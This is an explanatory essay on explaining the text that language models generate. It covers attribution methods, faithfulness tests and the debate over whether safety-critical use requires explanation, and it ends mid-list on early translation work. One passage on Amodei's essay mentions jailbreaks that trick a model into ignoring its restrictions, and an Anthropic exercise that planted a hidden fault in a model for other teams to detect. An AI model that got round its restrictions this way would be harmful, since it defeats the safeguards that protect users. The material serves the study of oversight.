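# Explaining the text that language models generate, and whether safety-critical use requires it

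## How language models generate text and what an explanation of it is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. People use such models to translate, summarize and answer questions. The network calculates its output using billions of numbers, called weights, that it learned in training, and nobody can tell by looking at them why it produced a particular sentence. Explainability research tries to find the reasons. Most of its methods were developed for classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few categories such as "spam" and "not spam", so they were designed to explain a single label rather than a whole text such as a translation or summary.

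People worry most about the lack of reasons for a model's output in safety-critical uses, where a wrong output can cause serious harm, as in medicine or aviation. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to list a patient's current medicines from the patient's record. The admission note lists warfarin, a blood thinner, at 5 mg a day. A later note records a switch from warfarin to apixaban, another blood thinner, but the model's summary reads "Takes warfarin 5 mg daily." A doctor who relies on that line may prescribe warfarin on top of apixaban, and the patient may bleed. The same model could draft the hospital newsletter without this risk, so "safety-critical" describes a use rather than a model.

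### From a prompt to a text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Rare words and technical terms tend to be split into several tokens, so a model may need more than one step to write a drug name.

At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The study found that", in Barolo's illustration, "participants" might get 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, while thousands of other tokens share the rest. A separate rule picks one token and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and so on until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Models that work this way are autoregressive. Each new token depends on the prompt and on the generated prefix, the part of the output that already exists.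 With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the output tokens, the probability of the whole text is a product over positions t:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

For example, a model given a patient's record might assign "warfarin" a probability of 0.6. If it picks "warfarin", it might then assign "5 mg" a probability of 0.9 (counting each as one token). The probability of generating "warfarin 5 mg" is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the model had picked "apixaban" first, the later probabilities would have been different.

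The decoding method is the rule that picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the most probable next token need not lead to the most probable text, and that greedy decoding tends to fall into repetitive loops. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and suits translation and summarization, where the input largely determines the output.

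Sampling draws the token at random. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line divided into pieces, each as long as one token's probability. The most probable token has the longest piece, but the dart often lands elsewhere. If the top token has probability 0.45 at every step, seven draws in a row will all pick it about once in 270 tries. Engineers usually adjust the probabilities before sampling. A low "temperature" makes the most probable tokens even more likely, while a high one evens out the probabilities. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches some threshold, typically 90 to 95%.

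When a model generates text by sampling, the summary that mentions warfarin is one of many it could have produced. An explanation can address why "warfarin" had a high probability, but the random draw that selected it carries no information about language or the patient. A high probability also marks a continuation as typical, not as true. Aboulalaâ stresses that nothing in the training objective refers to the world, so "warfarin" could be the most probable continuation merely because it often follows records like this one.

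Models also differ in how they use the input to produce the output. An encoder-decoder model has one part that processes the entire source text, with each position drawing on those before and after it, and another that writes the output token by token. A decoder-only model processes the prompt followed by the output as a single sequence, in which each position draws only on earlier ones. Decoder-only models now dominate, but Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found advantages to both designs in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, a comparison at Google DeepMind of models with up to about 8 billion weights. Decoder-only models made better use of computing power in initial training, while encoder-decoder models matched or beat them on various tasks after further training on instructions. Both designs generate autoregressively, and both can do sequence-to-sequence tasks, which turn one text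 into another. To explain a decoder-only model's output, an analyst has to mark where the input ends and the generated prefix begins, whereas an encoder-decoder model already keeps the two apart.

A classifier takes only an input x, with no prefix, and returns a score f(x) for each of a few labels. The analyst explains one of those scores. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 can generate about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens. Each token is also an input to the ones after it, so "explaining the output" can mean several different things, as Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*.

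### What counts as an explanation

A local explanation accounts for one output, and a global one describes how the model behaves in general. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) say that a physician wants a local explanation, about a particular patient, while a scientist looking for a broad pattern wants a global one. Much local work uses attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. Calderon and Reichart count these scores as an explanation only once someone has selected what is relevant and presented it in terms the reader understands.

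An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often conflated faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output, with plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

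People therefore cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its answer.

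Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that researchers would probably never find a perfectly faithful explanation. An explanation simplifies, so it will depart from the model on some inputs, and one such input is enough to refute it. They proposed judging faithfulness by degree instead, but researchers still have no agreed way to measure it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem, because every test is a proxy with its own assumptions and results can vary across tasks and models.

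### The passage that supports and the passage that caused

A doctor who doubts the warfarin line might ask where the record supports it, while an engineer might ask what made the model write it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source that supports a statement corroborative and a source that influenced the model contributive. Its contributive sources were training documents. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applied the distinction to documents in the prompt, and illustrated its importance with a model that misreads a fact and writes something false. A search for support may find nothing in that case, but a search for causes should find the passage that the model misread.

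A source link points from a generated statement to a passage that supports it, so it can be used to answer only the doctor's question. In the hospital example, it would lead to the admission note, which does list warfarin. It would not show whether the note caused the model to write the line or whether the model would have written "warfarin" for any patient with the same diagnosis.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, make the same point with the capital of Germany. A model can produce "Berlin" from what it retained in training and then attach a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks the same as a faithful one. To see how often this happens, they tested Command R+, which Cohere built to answer questions from documents and cite them. They took short phrases for which the model had cited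 a source, pasted them without supporting context into other documents, and asked the same questions again. When the phrase was pasted into a random document, the model cited that document in 116 of the 936 answers that repeated the phrase (12%). The share was 57% for documents the model had rated relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that the model often answers first and then looks for a matching source. Their experiment shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a source. It is weaker evidence about where the answers came from, because nobody looked inside the network. The experiment also covers only one model.

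### Three attribution tools on a classifier

LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients recur throughout the research on generated text, in versions that researchers have adapted to it. They are easier to follow on a classifier. Take an invented one that reads clinical notes and returns a probability for the label "drug allergy". In one note two words matter, A ("rash") and B ("penicillin"). Perturbation, which means removing or replacing parts of the input and running the model again, gives four scores:

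| Words left in the note | Probability of the label | Best straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | −0.025 |
| A only | 0.3 | 0.425 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.775 |

The last column is a small example of LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME makes many copies of an input with random words removed, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few words. The weights are the attribution. Here they are 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B. The fit misses every score by 0.125 because a weighted sum cannot represent the two words having a larger effect together than their separate effects added up.

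LIME also counts copies close to the original more heavily than distant ones, but the table counts all four equally. Counting the full note more heavily would raise the weights, towards 0.7 and 0.6 at the extreme. The weights therefore depend partly on settings the user chooses, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the fitting involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. LIME can still reveal which words a classifier relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on the word "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

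Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a reward fairly among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them a standard tool for explaining models under the name SHAP. The calculation adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each word contributes. If A comes first, it lifts the score from 0.1 to 0.3, a gain of 0.2, and B then adds 0.6. If B comes first, it adds 0.1 and A then adds 0.7. So A gets (0.2 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.45 and B gets (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35. For n words, with v(S) the score when only the words in the set S are present, the value of word i is

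φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The values always add up to the total effect, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The match with LIME's weights is an accident of having two words and counting the copies equally; Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings do not recover Shapley values, and they derive a weighting that does.

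Calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of words grows. Twenty words have more than a million subsets, so in practice SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets. Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022) also argue, in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, that scoring words individually is an oversimplification because words interact strongly. In the example, A alone adds 0.2, B alone adds 0.1, and the two together add a further 0.5. The Shapley values split that 0.5 evenly, giving A 0.45 and B 0.35, and a reader who sees only those two scores cannot tell that there was a joint effect.

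Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs access to the network's gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as an input changes slightly. The gradient at the input itself can mislead. If a score climbs from 0 to 1 and then levels off, the gradient on the level stretch is zero, although the input made all the difference. The method therefore starts from a neutral baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

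IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's score. For text, the inputs are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the network, and the baseline is often all zeros. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If the baseline scored 0.1, as the note without either word did, the attributions would total 0.8. If the score between the four known points followed 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.5ab, with a and b rising from 0 to 1, the method would again give 0.45 and 0.35.

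Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. If the score is the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3, integrated gradients credits the whole increase in the score to the first input, while Shapley values credit half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective. They claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to meet certain conditions, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others have since found counterexamples. They also give conditions that only integrated gradients meets.

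### The deletion test

Because the tools can disagree, researchers check their faithfulness, most commonly with the deletion test, which removes the parts that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. All three tools rank A above B in the allergy note. The ranking passes the test, because deleting A lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, a fall of 0.7, while deleting B lowers it to 0.3, a fall of 0.6. However, these falls don't measure how much each word contributes by itself. They add up to 1.3, well over the total effect of 0.8, because either deletion also removes the words' joint effect. A companion test keeps only the top-ranked part. Keeping only A gives a score of 0.3, so although A matters a great deal, it is far from enough to produce the original score by itself.

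Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted such tests because removing pieces of an input may make it unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower the score. The tests can also miss a piece that matters. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes a passage of software documentation that supports a model's answer but may score close to zero, because the model's weights already hold the same fact and removing the passage changes little. Duplicates within the input can have the same effect. If two notes in the patient's record list warfarin, deleting either one leaves the other in place, so each may seem not to matter.

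## Why explanation is said to be needed before deployment, and the case against

Despite doubts about attribution tools, some researchers who adapt them to generated text treat explanation as a condition for using language models where errors could cause harm. *SYNTAXSHAP* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) opens by saying of language models that, in safety-critical domains, "we need to ensure the explainability of their predictions". The introduction adds that the models still fail at tasks such as handling negation, then presents the paper's method, a version of Shapley values that takes grammar into account. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives a more modest reason for its method, MExGen, which is that there had been little work on attribution tools for generated text.

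Spelled out, the argument for requiring explanation first runs roughly like this:

1. Errors in safety-critical uses are costly.
2. Nobody can test a model on every input it will meet, so some harmful outputs will get past the tests.
3. Someone must therefore be able to catch or contest a wrong output when it appears.
4. To do that, the person has to know what the output rests on.
5. So nobody should use the model for such work until someone can explain its outputs.

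Few people would dispute that errors are harmful or that tests don't cover every case. But the phrase "what the output rests on" can mean either the evidence in the patient's record or the processing inside the network. A doctor can catch the false warfarin line by reading the later note about apixaban, without knowing anything about the network. The argument works only if people will miss some errors unless they also understand the processing.

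The argument for requiring explanations before deployment also assumes that the available explanations are good enough to reveal errors, and that doing without the model is safer than using it. If the nurse who would otherwise compile the list makes more mistakes than the model, delaying deployment harms patients.

People can gather evidence that a model's results are accurate without tracing how it reached them. A pharmacist who compared a thousand generated medicine lists with the patients' records, for example, would have good evidence of the lists' accuracy. Some versions of the argument for requiring explanation therefore contain a faulty inference. The 2025 survey *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* reasons that because nobody can trace how a model reached its results, there is no evidence that the results are accurate.

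### Rudin's case for models that need no explaining

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shares the worry about opaque models but wants people to replace them with inherently interpretable ones instead of explaining them afterwards. These are models simple enough to follow, such as a points score or a short list of if-then rules. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Rudin thinks that an explanation added to a black box afterwards won't be perfectly faithful. If it were, it would itself be an interpretable model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the black box on 90% of inputs misdescribes it on the other 10%, and the user can't tell which ones.

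Even an explanation that closely matches a model's predictions can be wrong about how the model makes them. Rudin considers a model that predicts from age and criminal history whether someone will be rearrested. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. It would give race as the reason for a defendant's prediction, although the model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US bail and parole decisions, of depending on race.

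The complexity of COMPAS also makes input errors more likely, because it needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules did about as well as COMPAS at predicting rearrest. The list predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three priors.

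Rudin suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker alternative would require organizations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin wrote with colleagues, restates the proposal more strictly, requiring the deployer to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Under that rule, organizations would probably use black boxes for such decisions rarely, if ever.

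The two versions of Rudin's rule could lead to different decisions about generated text. Rudin's evidence is mostly about predictions from structured data, where the columns of a table already mean something and simple methods often match complex ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But a list of three rules cannot write a discharge summary. The 2018 rule would therefore permit a language model until someone built an interpretable model that wrote as well. The 2021 version could bar the language model, because it would be very hard to prove that no such interpretable model exists.

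Either version is stronger when a hospital uses a language model for a task simpler than writing. If all the prescriptions are in a database, a short program could list every drug with an active order, and anyone could read the rule it follows. The hospital needs a language model only if the switch to apixaban is recorded in free text but not in the database.

### Amodei's case for looking inside

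In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes that when a generative model summarizes a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chose one word over another or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He argues that people keep such models out of many financial and safety-critical uses because they cannot fully limit the models' behavior, and a few mistakes could do great harm.

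Amodei's account of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, illustrates why tests leave gaps. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, and a huge number are possible. If developers could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and, more generally, put bounds on the errors a model can make.

Amodei has in mind something like a medical scan, in which the developer examines the whole model for faults before release, tries to fix them with further training and scans again. This differs from an explanation that a doctor reads next to a summary. Anthropic had tried a small version, in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams had to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

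Amodei expected a reliable scan within five to ten years, although Anthropic's own goal was to detect most model problems by 2027. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how the most powerful future systems work. But for now he opposed requiring companies to run such scans, because it wasn't clear what the law should make them do. He instead wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it planned to use interpretability to compete in industries that highly value explanations.

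The essay's claim that people do not use opaque models in many high-stakes settings needs qualifying, because opacity has evidently not stopped hospitals from adopting AI. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* describes clinical use of AI as still at an early stage but growing exponentially since 2018, with generative models apparently speeding it up.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

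One argument against requiring explanation before deployment comes from medicine, where evidence that patients get better can justify a treatment even if doctors don't know how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and its mechanism remains uncertain.

Relying on a plausible theory has sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to recur, but clinical trials eventually showed this to be false. Engineers understand the physics of bridges well enough to explain why one will hold. Doctors seldom understand the body that well, so requiring them to give reasons may lead them to choose a treatment with a plausible explanation over one that works.

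People can make this mistake even with an interpretable model. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care lowered their risk. The rating was right as a forecast of deaths under normal practice, but using it to decide who could safely go home would have been deadly. Knowing that the network relied on asthma would not by itself tell a doctor which use was safe. Someone had to ask which question could be answered with the data, and then test the model on that question. But if the role of asthma had stayed hidden, nobody would have thought to ask, so the case also gives some support to people who want to see what a model relies on.

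In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam caution against requiring clinical models to be explainable. They think explanations can help describe how a system behaves overall but not judge a single case, because users often can't tell whether the explanation of one case makes sense and rely on intuition instead. If a heat map highlights the kidney on a scan, the doctor sees a kidney, but the network may be responding to something else in the same pixels. In an example from Rudin, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one picture of a dog.

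The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, describes a different use for explanations, which is to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. This use is much closer to Amodei's scan than to an explanation for the doctor at the bedside.

### Reliability as the ground of trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, propose a theory of when to believe an opaque system, called computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their imaginary example, a system called "dose-AI" calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may trust a dose because dose-AI is reliable, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

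Durán and Jongsma take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data. They can also check that the results do not merely reflect a quirk of the model. The system's record of successes and failures counts too, as does expert judgment, which Durán and Jongsma consider especially important in medicine.

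Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on transparency. Suppose an analyst explains a black box with a second program that produces a heat map or a decision tree. The analyst then needs a reason to believe that this program describes the black box correctly, and it may be just as opaque. The argument goes a little too far, because a deletion test can compare an attribution with the model's behavior even if nobody understands either program. But such tests have their own weaknesses, so the analyst still relies on evidence that a method usually works. Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency, since they present reliabilism as a theory that does not require it but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

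Being justified in believing an algorithm's result does not settle what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the result and want to be safe. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss the same gap between believing a result and acting on it. They find some of the case for reliabilism compelling but still see reasons for fear.

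Another limit of reliability in the hospital is that a doctor can be justified in believing a reliable system and still be wrong. A system that gets 999 medicine lists in 1,000 right is reliable by most standards, so a doctor would be justified in believing any one of them, including the one with the error.

### Testing a text as one tests a scan

A trial of AI-supported mammography shows how much can be learned by measuring outcomes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported on the trial, which was randomized and took place in Sweden. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 105,915 women were randomly assigned to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. For 53,043 of them, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists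 would read the images, and helped with detection. For the other 52,872, two radiologists read the images without AI.

Radiologists using the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the other group, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The study met its main aim, which was to show that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure.

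Nobody had to explain the software's scores to obtain these figures. With the software, screening found about 67 more of every 1,000 cancers, and a hospital that waited for an explanation would have missed those at screening. But the trial did not compare software with and without explanations, so it can't show that explanations are useless. Radiologists also read the images in both groups, so the trial tested people working with a classifier rather than a classifier alone.

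Hospitals could run a similar trial on generated text if the task were narrow. They could assign wards at random to generated or handwritten medicine lists, then count prescribing errors and bleeds. They wouldn't need to test every possible record, because a random sample of real patients is enough to estimate how often the lists cause harm. So gaps in testing alone are not a reason to demand explanations. The estimate fails when new patients or records differ from those in the sample, which can also happen with classifiers. Rudin warns that accuracy can drop substantially when a hospital buys new x-ray equipment.

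Rare errors are harder to rule out. If pharmacists checked 3,000 randomly chosen lists and found no dangerous mistake, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,000. A hospital system producing 100,000 lists a year might still issue nearly 100 dangerous ones.

Generated text is also harder to evaluate than the reading of a scan. A screened woman either has cancer or doesn't, and the answer usually becomes clear with time. A discharge summary may contain dozens of statements, any of which could be false, out of date or misleading because of an omission, and two reviewers may disagree about what mattered. A general-purpose assistant is harder still to evaluate, because its users may ask for anything, so there is no fixed population of requests to sample.

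Language models also change quickly. The Swedish trial finished enrolling women in 2022 and published these results in 2026. On that schedule, a hospital would learn how well a language model worked only after its developer had replaced it several times.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer the critics point by point. They agree that explanations cannot replace evidence that a model works, but see no need to choose between them. Trials are slow and expensive, often enroll unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated. Developers could use explanations to discard an implausible model before spending money on a trial.

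Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison with drugs, pointing out that medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools. Only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because it can fail in ways that the operator has to control. Models also have characteristic failures, such as bias against a group of patients, loss of reliability when the input data changes, and dependence on accidental correlations. Cinà and colleagues therefore want more oversight of AI than of other treatments, but they think that only some systems need explaining. A tool that predicts complications might need it, while one that speeds up image reconstruction may not.

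Their answer to Ghassemi and colleagues is based on the kind of data. Unlike a pixel, a glucose value means something by itself, so a doctor who learns that a model relied on glucose can consider whether that was sensible. A patient's notes fall between the two. The word "warfarin" has a meaning, but its significance for the patient depends on whether "started" or "stopped" comes before it. An attribution that highlights "warfarin 5 mg" in the admission note is readable, but the same highlight could appear whether or not the patient still takes the drug, so the doctor would still have to find the later note.

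Cinà and colleagues write about medical AI in general, and sources that focus on generative models disagree about what to do about them. *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare* (2025) sees a critical need for explanation in clinical settings, because decisions about care affect lives profoundly and AI can give unreliable or biased results. That is a good reason to look for such results, but it doesn't establish that explanations will find them. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*, a review of clinical decision support, also regards opacity as a key obstacle to adoption and accountability, but it finds that tools such as SHAP give limited insight into large language models, and that methods for examining a network's internal mechanisms are promising but not ready for clinical use. If this assessment is right, strictly requiring explanations would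 for now amount to banning large language models from clinical use.

### Four purposes

Much of the disagreement comes from treating explanation as a single need. People want explanations of generated text for at least four purposes: debugging a model, catching a single error, contesting a decision and assigning responsibility. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), regards opacity as a problem only to the extent that it threatens two goals, which are models that work beyond their original data and good decisions by clinicians and machines together.

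Debugging is the strongest reason to require an explanation of the model itself. An engineer can read the patient's notes and see that the warfarin line is false, but the notes don't show why the model wrote it or which other patients the error will affect. The model may give more weight to the first note in a record, or confuse drugs that doctors prescribe for the same condition. Rudin cites a neural network for chest x-rays that used the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of machine. A network like that can perform well at the hospital where it was trained and poorly at another.

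Engineers can also use an imperfect explanation, because they can test what it suggests. If an attribution points to the order of the notes, they can reorder the notes in a few hundred records and see whether the errors change. If the explanation is wrong, they lose only an afternoon. None of this requires explaining every output, and engineers can do much of it before any patient is involved.

To catch a single error, a doctor mostly needs to check the output against the record. The record shows that the warfarin line is false, and a link to the relevant notes would make this quicker to check. A faithful explanation might even wrongly reassure the doctor, since the model did use a note that lists warfarin. Omissions are harder to catch. If the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, there is no sentence to explain or link to a source, so the doctor can find the gap only by searching the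 record.

The case for explanation is stronger when there is nothing to check the output against. If a model writes "high risk of readmission" about a patient who is still in hospital, the doctor cannot yet check whether it is right. Knowing that the model relied on an out-of-date address or another patient's test result would be a reason to ignore the prediction. An explanation can also be useful when a full check would take as long as doing the work by hand, but only if the explanations for wrong outputs look strange often enough for the doctor to notice.

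Contesting a decision requires knowing its grounds, and those depend on who decides. Suppose an insurance employee refuses a treatment after reading a generated summary. The patient can ask the employee for reasons and show that the summary is false, and neither step requires an explanation of the model. If the model makes the decision and nobody reviews it, its processing is the only place to look for the grounds. An unfaithful explanation is then particularly harmful, because the patient may spend an appeal disputing a factor that played no part, as a defendant might with race in Rudin's example. (What the law entitles people to is a separate matter.)

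Addressing complaints about discrimination may not require explaining any single decision. Calderon and Reichart note that a regulator might only want to know whether a model performs about equally well for two groups of people. Comparing the model's outputs for the two groups can answer that.

Responsibility usually depends on what people did. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors operate MRI scanners without fully understanding them and are still responsible for how they use them. After a bleed caused by the warfarin line, an investigator would want to know who approved the system, what tests they had seen, whether anyone had warned the doctor to check the lists, and whether the doctor had checked them. The investigator can answer most of these questions from logs and test reports if the hospital kept the exact input, the output and the model version.

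An explanation of the model becomes important if the hospital and the developer blame each other. The hospital may say that the model ignored a clear note about apixaban, and the developer may say that the hospital's software cut the note off before the model received it. The saved input would show whether the model received the note. If it did and still wrote "warfarin", the investigator needs to know why, as does the engineer who has to fix the model. Rudin's complaint that companies profit from black boxes without necessarily answering for the quality of individual predictions applies here too. An explanation could help to show that a model was at fault, but a contract or a law would still have to make its developer pay.

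## How much less research there is on generation, and why

Researchers who adapt attribution tools to generated text often say that earlier work concentrated on classifiers. Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* that explaining models that generate sequences "has seen little attention" by comparison. Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave much the same reason for developing MExGen three years later. Literature reviews offer a way to check this claim, but most cover nothing after 2022, and few reviewers counted papers by task.

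### Counts up to 2022

Mosca and colleagues reviewed 41 methods based on Shapley values, which they found by going through papers that cited Lundberg and Lee and had at least 15 citations themselves (10 for papers from 2021 and 2022). They concluded that researchers had not explored these methods in depth for sequence-to-sequence tasks such as translation and question answering. The methods seemed to suit only classification, with a few exceptions whose number they did not give.

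However, many of the 41 methods were designed to explain models that work on tables, images or graphs rather than text. Mosca and colleagues rated only six of the 32 entries in their table as ready to use on language. Methods designed for other purposes, such as explaining decision trees, are not evidence that researchers neglected text-generation tasks such as translation.

For *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020), Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues searched the main conferences from 2013 to 2019 for papers with words such as "explainability" or "interpretability" in their titles. They found 107 and kept the 50 that dealt with how a model arrives at a result. The most common topics were question answering, social media and social science, and grammatical tasks such as parsing.

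Judging by their titles, about four of the 50 papers (8%) concern generation. Their topics are explaining sequence-to-sequence models in general, simplifying sentences, matching input tokens to output tokens, and diagnosing translation systems. Including three papers on solving math word problems and one on a dialogue system would bring the total to eight (16%).

*Rationalization for explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) surveys 33 papers from 2007 to early 2022 on models that justify their outputs with text, either copied from the input or newly written. Two of the papers are about translation, and one of those explains a model that rates translations rather than writing them.

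The shortage is clearest in the available datasets. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) lists 65 datasets in which each example comes with an explanation, nearly always from a person. The list was open to every task, but only one dataset, SCAT, is plainly about generation. For SCAT, experts highlighted text in about 14,000 examples of document translation. Another 26 datasets are for question answering, but in most of those the answer is an option from a list, a yes or no, or a phrase copied from a passage.

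Interpreting these shares requires knowing how much generation research there was overall. In *From admission to discharge*, Klug, Beckh and colleagues (2024) sorted nearly 500 medical language processing papers from late 2018 to 2022 by task. Almost 30% were about classification and about 12.5% were about generating or summarizing text. So even if explanation researchers in medicine had no preference for classifiers, they would have published more than twice as much about them as about generation.

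Klug and colleagues also write that explanation methods are abundant for predictive tasks and lacking for generative ones. The papers they reviewed can't show whether this is true, because only 21 of them (4%) mentioned explainability. If 12.5% of those 21 were about generation, that would be two or three papers, too few to show whether generation is understudied. Outside medicine, the comparison would also have to include translation, which is a much larger research topic there.

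Up to 2022, then, there was a gap in both attribution methods and datasets of human explanations, partly because researchers worked less on generation.

### Early work on translation

Some research on explaining generation does exist. Danilevsky and colleagues use a 2015 translation paper by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio to illustrate what a heat map of a model's reasoning looks like. The paper's translation network used attention, a set of weights that determine how much each source word contributes to the next output word. The heat map shows those weights for each pair of source and output words. Attention was used this way in generation before it became one of the most common ways to explain classifiers. Danilevsky and colleagues add that researchers still disagree about how much attention explains.

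Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) went further, with a method for any system that turns one sequence into another. It works roughly as follows:

1. A separate network rewrites the source sentence many times, keeping each version close to the original.
2. The system under study translates every version.
3. For each word of the original translation, the analyst estimates how strongly its appearance depends on each source word.
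4. These estimates become a graph, with source words on one side, output words on the other, and a weighted link between each pair.
5. An algorithm cuts the graph into groups of closely linked words, and the strongest groups are the explanation.

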